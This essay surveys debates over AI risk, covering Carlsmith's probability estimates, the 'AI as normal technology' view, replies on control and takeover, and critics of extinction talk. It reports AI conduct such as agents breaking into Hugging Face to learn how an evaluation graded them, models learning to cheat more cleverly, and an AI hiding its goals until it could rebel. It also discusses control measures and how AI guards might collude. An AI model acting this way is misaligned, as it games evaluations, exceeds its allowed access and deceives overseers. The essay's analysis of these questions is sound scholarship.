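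An AI's behaviour could change suddenly even if its abilities grow gradually. As Carlsmith also warns, an AI with bad goals might cooperate until it could rebel successfully. A small increase in ability could take it to that point, and developers would have had no earlier failures to learn from. But this requires an AI that plans far ahead and conceals its goals from everyone who examines it, including other AI systems. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, or that it is the normal result of training.

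Yudkowsky once told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Kraus calls such confidence premature, and it goes well beyond what the argument supports. To justify that figure, Yudkowsky would have to show that almost every way of avoiding the disaster will fail, and analogies with evolution and cavalry cannot show that.

### Carlsmith's six premises

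In a report written at Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith estimated how likely a catastrophe of this kind was by 2070. He split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability. The premises concern AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand reasonably well what they would gain by having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion.

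Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true, which is what allows Carlsmith to multiply them.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
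| Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith was worried about AI, but he put the chance that alignment would prove difficult at only 40%. He thought it would be very hard to build a system that wouldn't seek power in any circumstances, but developers only need one that behaves in the circumstances it actually meets, and they can limit its abilities and monitor it. He also expected ordinary testing to expose many problems, and companies to have strong reasons not to release something dangerous.

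He gave another 40% chance that great damage would lead to humans losing all power. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of the end of human control. A disaster on that scale could also provoke bans and treaties that seem politically impossible now. Nuclear accidents helped turn countries such as the United States away from nuclear power.

Readers today are especially likely to disagree about two of Carlsmith's inputs, the probability that such systems become feasible by 2070 and the probability that aligning them is much harder than building attractive but misaligned ones. The table below varies these two and keeps his values for the other four.

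| Feasible by 2070 | Alignment much harder | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 40% | 5.1% |
| 95% | 40% | 7.5% |
| 95% | 80% | 15.0% |
| 95% | 10% | 1.9% |

Someone who has become almost sure that powerful AI is coming should raise their estimate of the total risk by less than half. Their view of alignment matters much more, since it moves the estimate from about 2% to 15%. In practice, the inputs would probably change together. If powerful systems arrive in 2030 rather than 2065, researchers have less time to learn how to align them, so the probability of misalignment should rise too.

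The premises also show where Carlsmith disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares. If people build such systems and have strong incentives to deploy them, his remaining four probabilities multiply to about 10%. Reaching 90% would require a probability of about 97% for each of the four. The comparison is rough, because Yudkowsky and Soares have a more powerful kind of AI in mind, but it puts the two estimates about a factor of nine apart even without any disagreement over when AI will arrive.

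Carlsmith called his numbers unstable. When he used low and high estimates for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what was on his mind. In May 2022 he said it had risen to more than 10%.

### Whether multiplying premises misleads

Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple stage fallacy" for the mistake of splitting an event into many stages and multiplying their probabilities until the event looks improbable. People may be reluctant to call any stage nearly certain. A forecaster who never gives a stage more than 90% can't reach a combined probability above 53% for six stages, or 35% for ten, however strong the evidence is.

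People may also find it hard to suppose that the earlier premises are true. If AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage, the world would have ignored or mishandled many warnings, which is a reason to doubt that it would recover. Someone who judges the chance of recovery by how governments behave today will miss this. The conclusion can also be true even if a premise is false. For example, scientists might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong commercial incentive.

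Carlsmith accepts that last point and treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound on catastrophe from power-seeking AI. He would add a percentage point or two for routes that his premises leave out. But he denies that using fewer premises is automatically better, since some events require many things to go wrong, and a short argument can obscure them. He tried a version with only three premises, which he put at 65%, 35% and 20%, and their product was again about 5%. This is a weak check, because he was trying to keep his answers consistent.

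The same method can overstate the risk if a premise contains several conditions that the forecaster has not noticed. To take power permanently, an AI might have to acquire resources, escape detection, defeat rival systems and then keep control. Suppose each of these has a 70% chance given the ones before it. The chance of all four is then 24%, well below Carlsmith's 40%, and the total risk falls from 5.1% to 3.1%. So a forecaster can lower the estimate by splitting premises or raise it by merging them, without learning anything new about AI.

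Carlsmith himself had two broader doubts. Detailed visions of the future are usually wrong, often in ways that nobody discussed beforehand, and the people he talked to most about AI risk were friends and colleagues "*heavily* selected for being concerned". He tried to allow for both problems but had no reliable way to do it. His figure is therefore more useful for finding where people disagree than for judging how likely the catastrophe is.

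### Whether unworried people are complacent

Someone could read Carlsmith's report, agree that powerful AI is almost inevitable, and conclude that alignment will probably be manageable. With the figures above, that person would put the risk at about 2%. They might be badly wrong, but they have considered every step, so complacency is a poor explanation of their view.

Yann LeCun's views are harder to reconcile with the idea that understanding AI leads to worry. He shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, and was Meta's chief AI scientist. According to TVW, he considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown and is more afraid that a few organisations will control AI, and with it the information people receive. If he is wrong about where AI is heading, ignorance of how it works is unlikely to be the reason.

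Other people are surely complacent. Turing suspected that many opponents of the idea of thinking machines had no rational argument and simply disliked it. Someone who dismisses the danger out of such dislike has no good reason to be calm. But people can worry for bad reasons just as easily, and Carlsmith's remark about his friends shows that they can absorb the worry from those around them.

"Complacent" can also describe how people act on a risk they fully understand. A person who accepts Carlsmith's 5% estimate and still opposes every precaution might deserve the word, as might a developer who expects a one-in-ten chance of disaster and carries on. Explaining the argument to them again would not help, because they already accept it.

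Surveys can test whether unworried people generally know less about AI, but even a clear answer would not make the argument about AI stronger or weaker. Alignment could be easy even if every unworried person were ignorant about AI, and an AI could conceal its goals from them even if they were all experts.

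## The case that AI will remain a controllable technology

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect AI to keep getting more capable and people to stay in charge of it. They made the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform society too, but over decades. They see AI as a tool, predict that it will remain one for as far ahead as anyone can usefully plan, and think people can keep control of it without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs.

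Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also doubt that today's AI is close to superintelligence. Their reasons are different, though, so evidence that refuted one of these views might not refute the others.

### Why powerful AI might change the world slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of a technology into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Innovation turns those methods into products and applications. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the product's wider spread through society, which may not happen until companies, laws and habits change.

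Different factors limit the speed of each stage. Researchers tend to concentrate on popular ideas, and for decades they neglected the neural networks on which today's AI depends. Applications take longer to build when mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed only hours because losing a practice game has no consequences. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle, but this took over two decades because developers could not safely let an unproven car practise on every road.

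Adoption can be slow even when a product looks ready. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting cases doctors had already spotted. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to be cautious.

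New technology can take even longer to spread through the economy. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and their workers' jobs around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor think a similar delay with AI is easy to miss in widely quoted statistics on its use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

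Speeding up one stage may therefore do little to shorten the whole process. Suppose a new drug takes two years to design and eight years to test on patients and get through official review. An AI that designed it instantly would cut the total only from ten years to eight.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, doubt that recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because an AI that improves its own design would still face external obstacles. Their forecast does not depend on AI progress slowing down, so they say that neither a disappointing new model nor a startling one should change anyone's mind about it. They admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

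So far the economy has behaved roughly as they expected. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) noted that three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan recalls that Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan concludes that people who work in a field know more than AI experts about what AI can do for it.

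### Whether the most cautious users set the pace

The most detailed reply comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then escapes human control. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied only the most careful users. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but doctors can open a chatbot on their phones without asking anyone. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

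Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The questions and samples must have been very different. The two sides disagree about how people use AI now, as well as about the future.

The AI Futures Project thinks the users that matter most are AI companies, governments and the military. AI companies face little regulation and already use their latest models in their own research. Military use is harder to assess, and Narayanan and Kapoor left it out of their essay because much of it is secret. The omission is serious because a military that feared falling behind might accept risks that a hospital would not.

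I think the economic argument survives this reply better than the argument about safety.

The job market depends on what millions of employers do, and most of them are slow to change, but a takeover could begin inside a single company that was already using its newest system to write code and run experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor say their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, and that a reader can accept one without the other.

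### Why they separate intelligence from power

Narayanan and Kapoor base their safety argument on a distinction between intelligence and power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another such tool. They therefore compare AI with people who are using it, and see no useful sense in which AI alone would be more intelligent.

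Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they think greater capability leads to loss of control only if it first gives an AI a lot of power. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone could keep power from a sufficiently capable system, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor think limiting its power is more promising.

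They also think few important tasks are like chess, where machines far outplay people because the game rewards fast calculation. They make the testable prediction that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. An AI that raised more money for charity than a human fundraiser would not clearly refute the prediction about persuasion, since people often give willingly.

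The AI Futures Project sees no reason why human performance should be the limit. Someone writing in 1980 might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters, but superforecasters later beat them, and teams with better tools did better still. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the human level isn't fixed, because people will keep improving as their tools do.

This answer works only while the AI is helping. If an AI were working against its users, the relevant comparison would be between that AI and people with whatever other tools they could still trust. So even if we distinguish intelligence from power, we still need to know whether AI systems will do what people want.

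### How people would keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor think control does not require solving alignment. They reject the idea that a person must approve every action, because reviewers would soon approve everything without looking. They recommend methods that engineers already use on other systems:

- Auditors test a system before its release and at intervals afterwards.
- Monitoring software alerts people when the system behaves unexpectedly.
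- The system gets only the access it needs for its task, a rule that security engineers call least privilege.
- Circuit breakers stop it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold.
- Designers make its actions reversible where they can.

Simpler and more reliable AI systems can also monitor more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a growing part of many people's jobs, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to running machines.

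People who think AI will remain controllable expect companies to want that control, because unreliable AI is bad for business. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had a strong reputation for safety and did well, while Uber had a poor one and sold its self-driving unit. But it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm harmed anyone, so social media companies faced weaker consequences for neglecting safety, and regulators were slow to act. Market pressure therefore protects people best when they can see the harm and trace it to a product.

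Narayanan and Kapoor also expect ordinary testing to catch dangerous goals early. If a robot broke traffic laws when told to fetch paperclips quickly, it would be withdrawn before anyone put it in charge of a factory. An AI that hid its goals during testing would be harder to catch, but they regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers can inspect a system's internal workings, use other AI to look for deception, and add safeguards outside the system in case these checks fail.

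The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to the human level, and would use them to gain time. But it thinks they will fail against much more capable AI. Good passwords protect people from ordinary criminals, but an intelligence agency facing a hostile state also has to make sure that its own staff are loyal. Similarly, if several AI systems have bad goals, the ones guarding the others might make a deal with them.

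Events in 2026 strained these controls. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe how hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground between the cybersecurity community and AI safety researchers, who mostly see such incidents as a crisis for alignment. Paul Christiano is much more alarmed. He thinks the attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, and that the main things missing were an ambition to take over completely and a view of humans as obstacles (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

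Both readings fit a failure that people survived and could study. Narayanan and Kapoor can argue that companies will now build better barriers, as engineers do after other accidents. Christiano warns that training against such failures can backfire, because models that developers penalise for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Whether failures make AI safer depends on which happens more often.

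### LeCun on dominance and language models

LeCun argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. In a 2019 essay for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that this desire evolved in social animals that competed for status and mates, and that AI has no such history. LeCun often points to orangutans, which are intelligent but mostly solitary and show little interest in ruling others.

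This is a good answer to the assumption that a clever machine will be ambitious, but it doesn't answer Yoshua Bengio's argument that an AI could resist being switched off simply because it had a task to finish. LeCun responds that designers can build in objectives that act as guardrails, so that the system pursues a task only in ways those objectives allow. But specifying such objectives correctly is a large part of what alignment researchers have been trying to do.

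He also argues that language models will not lead to human-level AI. They learn mainly from text, whereas a child learns how the world works by watching and touching it. LeCun wants systems that build an internal model of the world and use it to plan. He has also argued that errors accumulate as a language model writes. If each step has an independent chance *e* of going irrecoverably wrong, the chance of getting through *n* steps is

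(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 1% per step, a model would get through 100 steps about 37% of the time, and through 1,000 steps almost never. But if it noticed and fixed nine in ten of its errors, the effective rate would fall to 0.1%, and it would get through 1,000 steps about 37% of the time. LeCun's argument therefore depends on models being unable to correct themselves. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) cited mounting evidence that agents can work on some kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. This counts against the simplest form of the argument, although it doesn't show that language models can learn everything a person can.

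LeCun could be right that language models will never reach human-level intelligence but wrong that their successors will be safe. The planning systems he wants to build resemble the AI in Joseph Carlsmith's argument more closely than a simple chatbot does.

### Marcus on unreliable AI

Marcus has argued for years that neural networks handle unfamiliar situations badly. They can answer a question correctly and then fail on a slightly altered version, or state falsehoods confidently. He does not think more data and computing power alone will fix this. He wants hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, like those in ordinary computer programs.

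Despite his doubts, he worries about AI. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he told the US Senate that AI needed much stronger oversight. He argues that AI can be dangerous without being superintelligent. A mediocre system can spread false information or help criminals, and it can do serious damage if people trust it with decisions it cannot make reliably.

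Modern AI agents make Marcus's prediction harder to judge. Many combine a language model with tools that run code or check proofs. Marcus counts such combinations as support for his hybrid approach, but someone else could call them language models with good tools. If they became reliable, he could still be right about neural networks on their own, but there would be one less reason to think that powerful AI is far away.

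| View | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Society changes over decades, and people keep control even as AI becomes much more capable | AI far surpasses trained teams at forecasting or harmful persuasion, or gains lasting power despite well-designed safeguards |
| LeCun on dominance | AI will not seek to dominate unless people build it to | Systems repeatedly seek power although nobody trained or told them to |
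| LeCun on language models | Language models alone will not reach the human level | A system that is mainly a language model does most intellectual work as well as skilled people |
| Marcus | Larger neural networks alone will stay unreliable on unfamiliar problems | Such a network handles unfamiliar problems reliably without symbolic tools |

If AI gained lasting power, that would most clearly refute Narayanan and Kapoor's view that it will remain controllable, but the evidence would come too late to be useful. Their predictions about AI's ability to forecast and persuade could fail much earlier, and those failures would be more useful as warnings.

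### Attackers, and the choice between resilience and restriction

Thompson called the original essay one of the best and wisest pieces he had seen about AI and accepted much of its economic argument, but he disagreed with it about how dangerous AI is. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's summary, he thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because it develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee, and that this justifies "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies may release.

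Slow adoption does not protect against misuse. A criminal can start using a new model on the day of its release, even if a hospital spends years deciding whether to use it. Kapoor and Narayanan agree in their answer to Thompson that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They say their case on misuse rests instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society has prepared.

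Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is software that searches automatically for security flaws. It has outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download it for free. Defenders benefited because they could run it on their own systems, often with better access than an attacker had, and fix the flaws it found. The change still caused disruption, and in the early years of the internet teenagers could bring down major shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, leaving schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

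They want governments to respond by investing in resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For instance, governments could pay experts to find flaws in hospital software or require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. These precautions would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

The alternative is to limit who can obtain powerful AI, which Kapoor and Narayanan call nonproliferation. They think its drawbacks would outweigh its benefits. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas many people know how to build AI. They estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. To maintain that gap, a government would need ever stricter controls over what people could publish and build. They also cite the 1990s, when the US government restricted encryption software because criminals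 might use it. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping.

They don't oppose every restriction. They think that voluntary testing before release could give defenders useful time, and that limiting access might help in the short run. But they worry that a society that relied on restrictions would be unprepared when they failed. Narayanan adds in his slides that the eventual shock would be more sudden.

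Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience requires many agencies and organisations to act together, which the US government has been bad at. If the government is too slow to protect hospitals in time, a few months of restricted access could matter a great deal. The two approaches also work better together than the word "alternative" suggests, since a delay is most useful when a government uses it to repair its defences.

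The AI Futures Project objects that giving defenders better AI does not help if that AI is misaligned too. The case for resilience also assumes that people will still be able to recover. That is reasonable for most cyberattacks, and perhaps for a pandemic, but not for a permanent loss of control. The case is therefore much stronger for misuse than for takeover.

### Which worries this view supports

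Narayanan and Kapoor think the public has plenty to worry about. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute lists mass surveillance, job losses in particular occupations, growing inequality, the decline of the free press and the concentration of power. All of these can happen while AI does exactly what its owners want. In his slides, Narayanan advises people to worry about "unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence".

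On this view, the Americans who told Quinnipiac that misuse worried them more than autonomous AI had the better-founded fear. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in the Breakthrough Journal, expresses doubt that AI agents act of their own volition, but points out that governments and criminals could do terrible damage with software that has no will of its own. LeCun's fear that a few companies will control what people read is also about the owners of AI more than AI itself.

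Which AI risk people fear most affects the policies they favor. Someone afraid of an AI takeover might want a few closely supervised companies to hold all the most powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would give those companies and their supervisors too much power and expose everyone to the same flaws. They would rather encourage competition and openly available models, which the AI safety community sees as a way to lose control of AI. But they and the AI Futures Project both support transparency rules, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

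Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could help settle the question. The AI Futures Project replies that uncertainty is no reason to act as if a danger were absent. In early 2020, some people dismissed warnings of a COVID-19 pandemic because they relied on unproven assumptions about how the virus would spread outside China. That example was chosen with hindsight, and many other alarms have proved false, but it shows that waiting for proof can be harmful.

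Someone could also accept nearly everything in the original essay and still worry about takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome, and they refuse to give probabilities for other outcomes, which they think have no sound basis. Even if AI most likely stays under human control, there could still be a one-in-ten chance that it doesn't, roughly the level of risk that alarmed Evan Hubinger.

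## The case that talk of extinction misleads the public

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the fear of an AI takeover but are willing to debate it. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, think the debate itself does harm. In their view, talk of extinction misleads people about what AI is, who is responsible for it and whom it is already hurting.

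Bender, Gebru and two colleagues made this case in a statement for DAIR (2023). They were responding to an open letter, signed by Gary Marcus among others, that called for a six-month pause and warned of "powerful digital minds". They argued that such language exaggerates what the software can do, leads people to trust it too much, and shifts blame from the builders to the machine. They also complained that the letter ignored harm already under way from companies exploiting workers and taking other people's data, from the spread of synthetic images and text, and from a few people gaining too much power. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do, and they wanted gig workers, artists and migrants facing automated border controls to have a say.

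Bender later wrote a book, *The AI Con*, with the sociologist Alex Hanna. According to KQED, they describe people who promise an AI utopia and people who predict doom as two sides of the same coin. *Nature* made a similar complaint in a 2023 editorial, arguing that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment, spurs countries to compete and weakens the case for regulation. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, has promoted the editorial. The institute's director, Amba Kak, said that letters by industry leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation".

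The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argued in October 2026 that the industry had set the terms of the debate. He said technology companies had exploited old stories about intelligent machines, cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose work nobody else can understand, and presented technical progress as almost a law of nature. The presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight* could only reply "Wow. Oh my god." when Geoffrey Hinton told the programme that a risk of over 10% was "not unreasonable".

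The critics have a strong case about responsibility. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, many reports said the AI had "gone rogue". A month before his October article, Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's plainer explanation that OpenAI's engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Ball adds that the engineers could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention. They weren't, and carelessness is one way people could lose control of a more capable system, so someone who accepts Mitchell's explanation and blames OpenAI more may still have reason to be just as worried.

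The rest of the case depends on three testable claims: that AI companies gain from talk of extinction, that this talk causes the public's fear, and that attention to extinction reduces attention to other harms.

### Whether AI companies gain from the story

Warning that a product could end civilisation can also advertise it, by implying that it is very powerful. In May 2026 Bender told the BBC that such warnings were part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power" (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). Company leaders have helped to spread them. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were among more than 350 people who signed a one-sentence statement on extinction from AI (Goudarzi, 2023). It called reducing the risk "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

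*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with cigarette makers. In December 1953, tobacco executives met at New York's Plaza Hotel and decided to respond to evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies instead flood the public with talk of possible future risks.

Playing up the dangers of its own products would be an unusual strategy for a company. Torben Swoboda, Risto Uuk and colleagues point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that executives, including those in tobacco and energy, have usually played such dangers down. They found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused more investment in AI. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success could explain both the increase and the fear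 of extinction. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he has a stake in this dispute too.

By September 2026, talk of extinction was also creating problems for the companies. Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Gary Marcus called for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products. The argument over Coxon's resignation extended to Anthropic's planned stock market flotation, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. The warnings may still have helped the companies earlier, since they could have attracted investors in 2023 even if they frightened voters three years later.

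Not all the critics think the companies are lying. Ball believes Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, and he cites Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who says talk of extinction may provide a smokescreen whether or not anyone intends it to. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing their most dangerous agents with almost no effect on projected revenue. He guesses that they continue because their leaders believe technology will either save the world or destroy it. If he is right, commercial interest explains less of the companies' behaviour than Bender suggests.

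It explains even less about the people who left AI companies. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, Forlini (2026) reports in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the dangers. Mrinank Sharma, a safety specialist, left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", according to the philosopher John Gray (2026) in *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it*.

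Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable resignations or mass statements over safety since 2023. In one of these, a July 2026 letter, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The letter is weaker evidence than a resignation, because its signatories kept their jobs and slower development might benefit a company that is already ahead.

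Swoboda and colleagues report that OpenAI whistleblowers made a complaint in July 2024 alleging that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. If this is true, it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the company wants everyone to be afraid of its technology. But a company might welcome vague warnings from its chief executive and still suppress specific ones from its staff.

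Some of the people giving warnings don't work for AI companies. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the pause letter, is a university professor. Bender, Gebru and their colleagues describe academics in the field as "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley", and AI researchers can gain grants and fame from their subject's importance. These incentives might explain some of the support for the letter, but they cannot explain the warnings that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener gave decades before there was an AI industry.

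### Where the public's fear comes from

Public fear depends partly on what people hear. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* describes how public talk of extinction faded after 2023. That may help explain the fall in concern that YouGov measured by the end of 2024, but it doesn't show who started that talk.

AI companies did not invent the talk of extinction. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* mostly traced the dominant stories about AI to science fiction. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who told the Associated Press about his fears, mentioned *The Terminator*. In *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, O'Connell (2026) recalls meeting Nick Bostrom and people who shared his fears more than a decade ago, when AI was still an abstract idea to most of the public. Bostrom imagined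 a stationery company telling a superintelligent machine to make as many paper clips as possible. The machine then turns all available matter, including people, into paper clips or the means of making them. O'Connell didn't believe the prediction, but he heard it years before any company was selling a popular chatbot.

Many of the people O'Connell met worked in AI, so the industry and the people making these predictions were never clearly separate. Newport thinks ideas like theirs influenced Altman and Dario Amodei. If so, the story and the companies helped create each other. The companies have since given the story a much larger audience. Ball accepts that the warnings are old, and suggests that Coxon's post may have been a last straw for people already uneasy about the pace of change. Forlini adds that the attack on Hugging Face had just given the public a concrete example of AI behaving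 dangerously.

### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other worries

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited everyone through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology. Nobody could take part twice.

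Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate dangers or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same for every topic.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February, Hoes and Gilardi asked them how capable AI was of causing each. They worried that this question mixed up probability and severity, so in May they asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions.

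In the June study, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. That is odd if they had extinction in mind, and a reason not to rely too heavily on the impact scale.

The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June, on a five-point scale. If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, the same headlines should also have lowered their ratings of those harms. The table shows how the ratings of immediate harms differed from the control group's.

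| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | June study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occurred (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 supports the distraction claim. Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, which makes chance findings more likely, and after they corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The June study did not reproduce the fall, and its reported statistics are hard to reconcile with a true fall of more than about 0.2 points. Reading a few headlines about extinction therefore does not seem to make people care much less about AI's present harms, at least straight afterwards.

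Bender and Gebru, however, worry about more than how individuals feel. A participant can rate both extinction and biased software as eight out of ten, because a high rating for one does not lower the other. But newspapers have limited space, and legislators limited time. Suppose a newspaper publishes ten stories a week about AI and cuts those about fraud from six to two to make room for extinction. Its readers might still rate fraud as a serious problem, and an experiment like this one would find no distraction, but frauds its reporters would have exposed could go unnoticed.

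The experiments also measured the effect of a few minutes' reading, not years of news. Everyone in the control group had lived through 2023, when extinction was often in the headlines, so the experiments tested only the effect of hearing the story again. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, accepts the result as evidence that extinction talk does not distract individuals. It leaves open whether such talk affects funding, regulation and the choice of experts.

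### What legislators have done

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) think talk of extinction is already visibly affecting policy. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, and found many bold, poorly supported claims and few discussions of corporate power or politics. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament in September 2023. In California, the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the one-sentence statement, helped draft the bill SB 1047.

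The California bill is poor evidence that extinction talk protects companies from regulation, since it would have required safety tests of AI models and made large companies legally liable. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because of the burden on the state's AI companies, but signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Britain's House of Lords said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

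In these cases, legislators did not forget present harms, but they might have done more about them without the talk of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues cite steady or growing interest in AI ethics since the warnings began, but that interest could have grown faster without them. A better test would be to count news stories, hearings and grants on fraud, bias and surveillance before and after a burst of extinction coverage, such as that of September 2026.

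Someone can accept the distraction argument without denying the danger. AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning organisation where Kayser-Bril is head of journalism, takes long-term risks seriously but objects that superintelligence gets too much attention when existing models already need governing.

### What a motive can show

Even if AI companies profit from every warning, the warnings could be true. A man who sells water filters has a reason to tell you your water is contaminated, but it may still be contaminated. His motive is a reason to test the water instead of taking his word for it.

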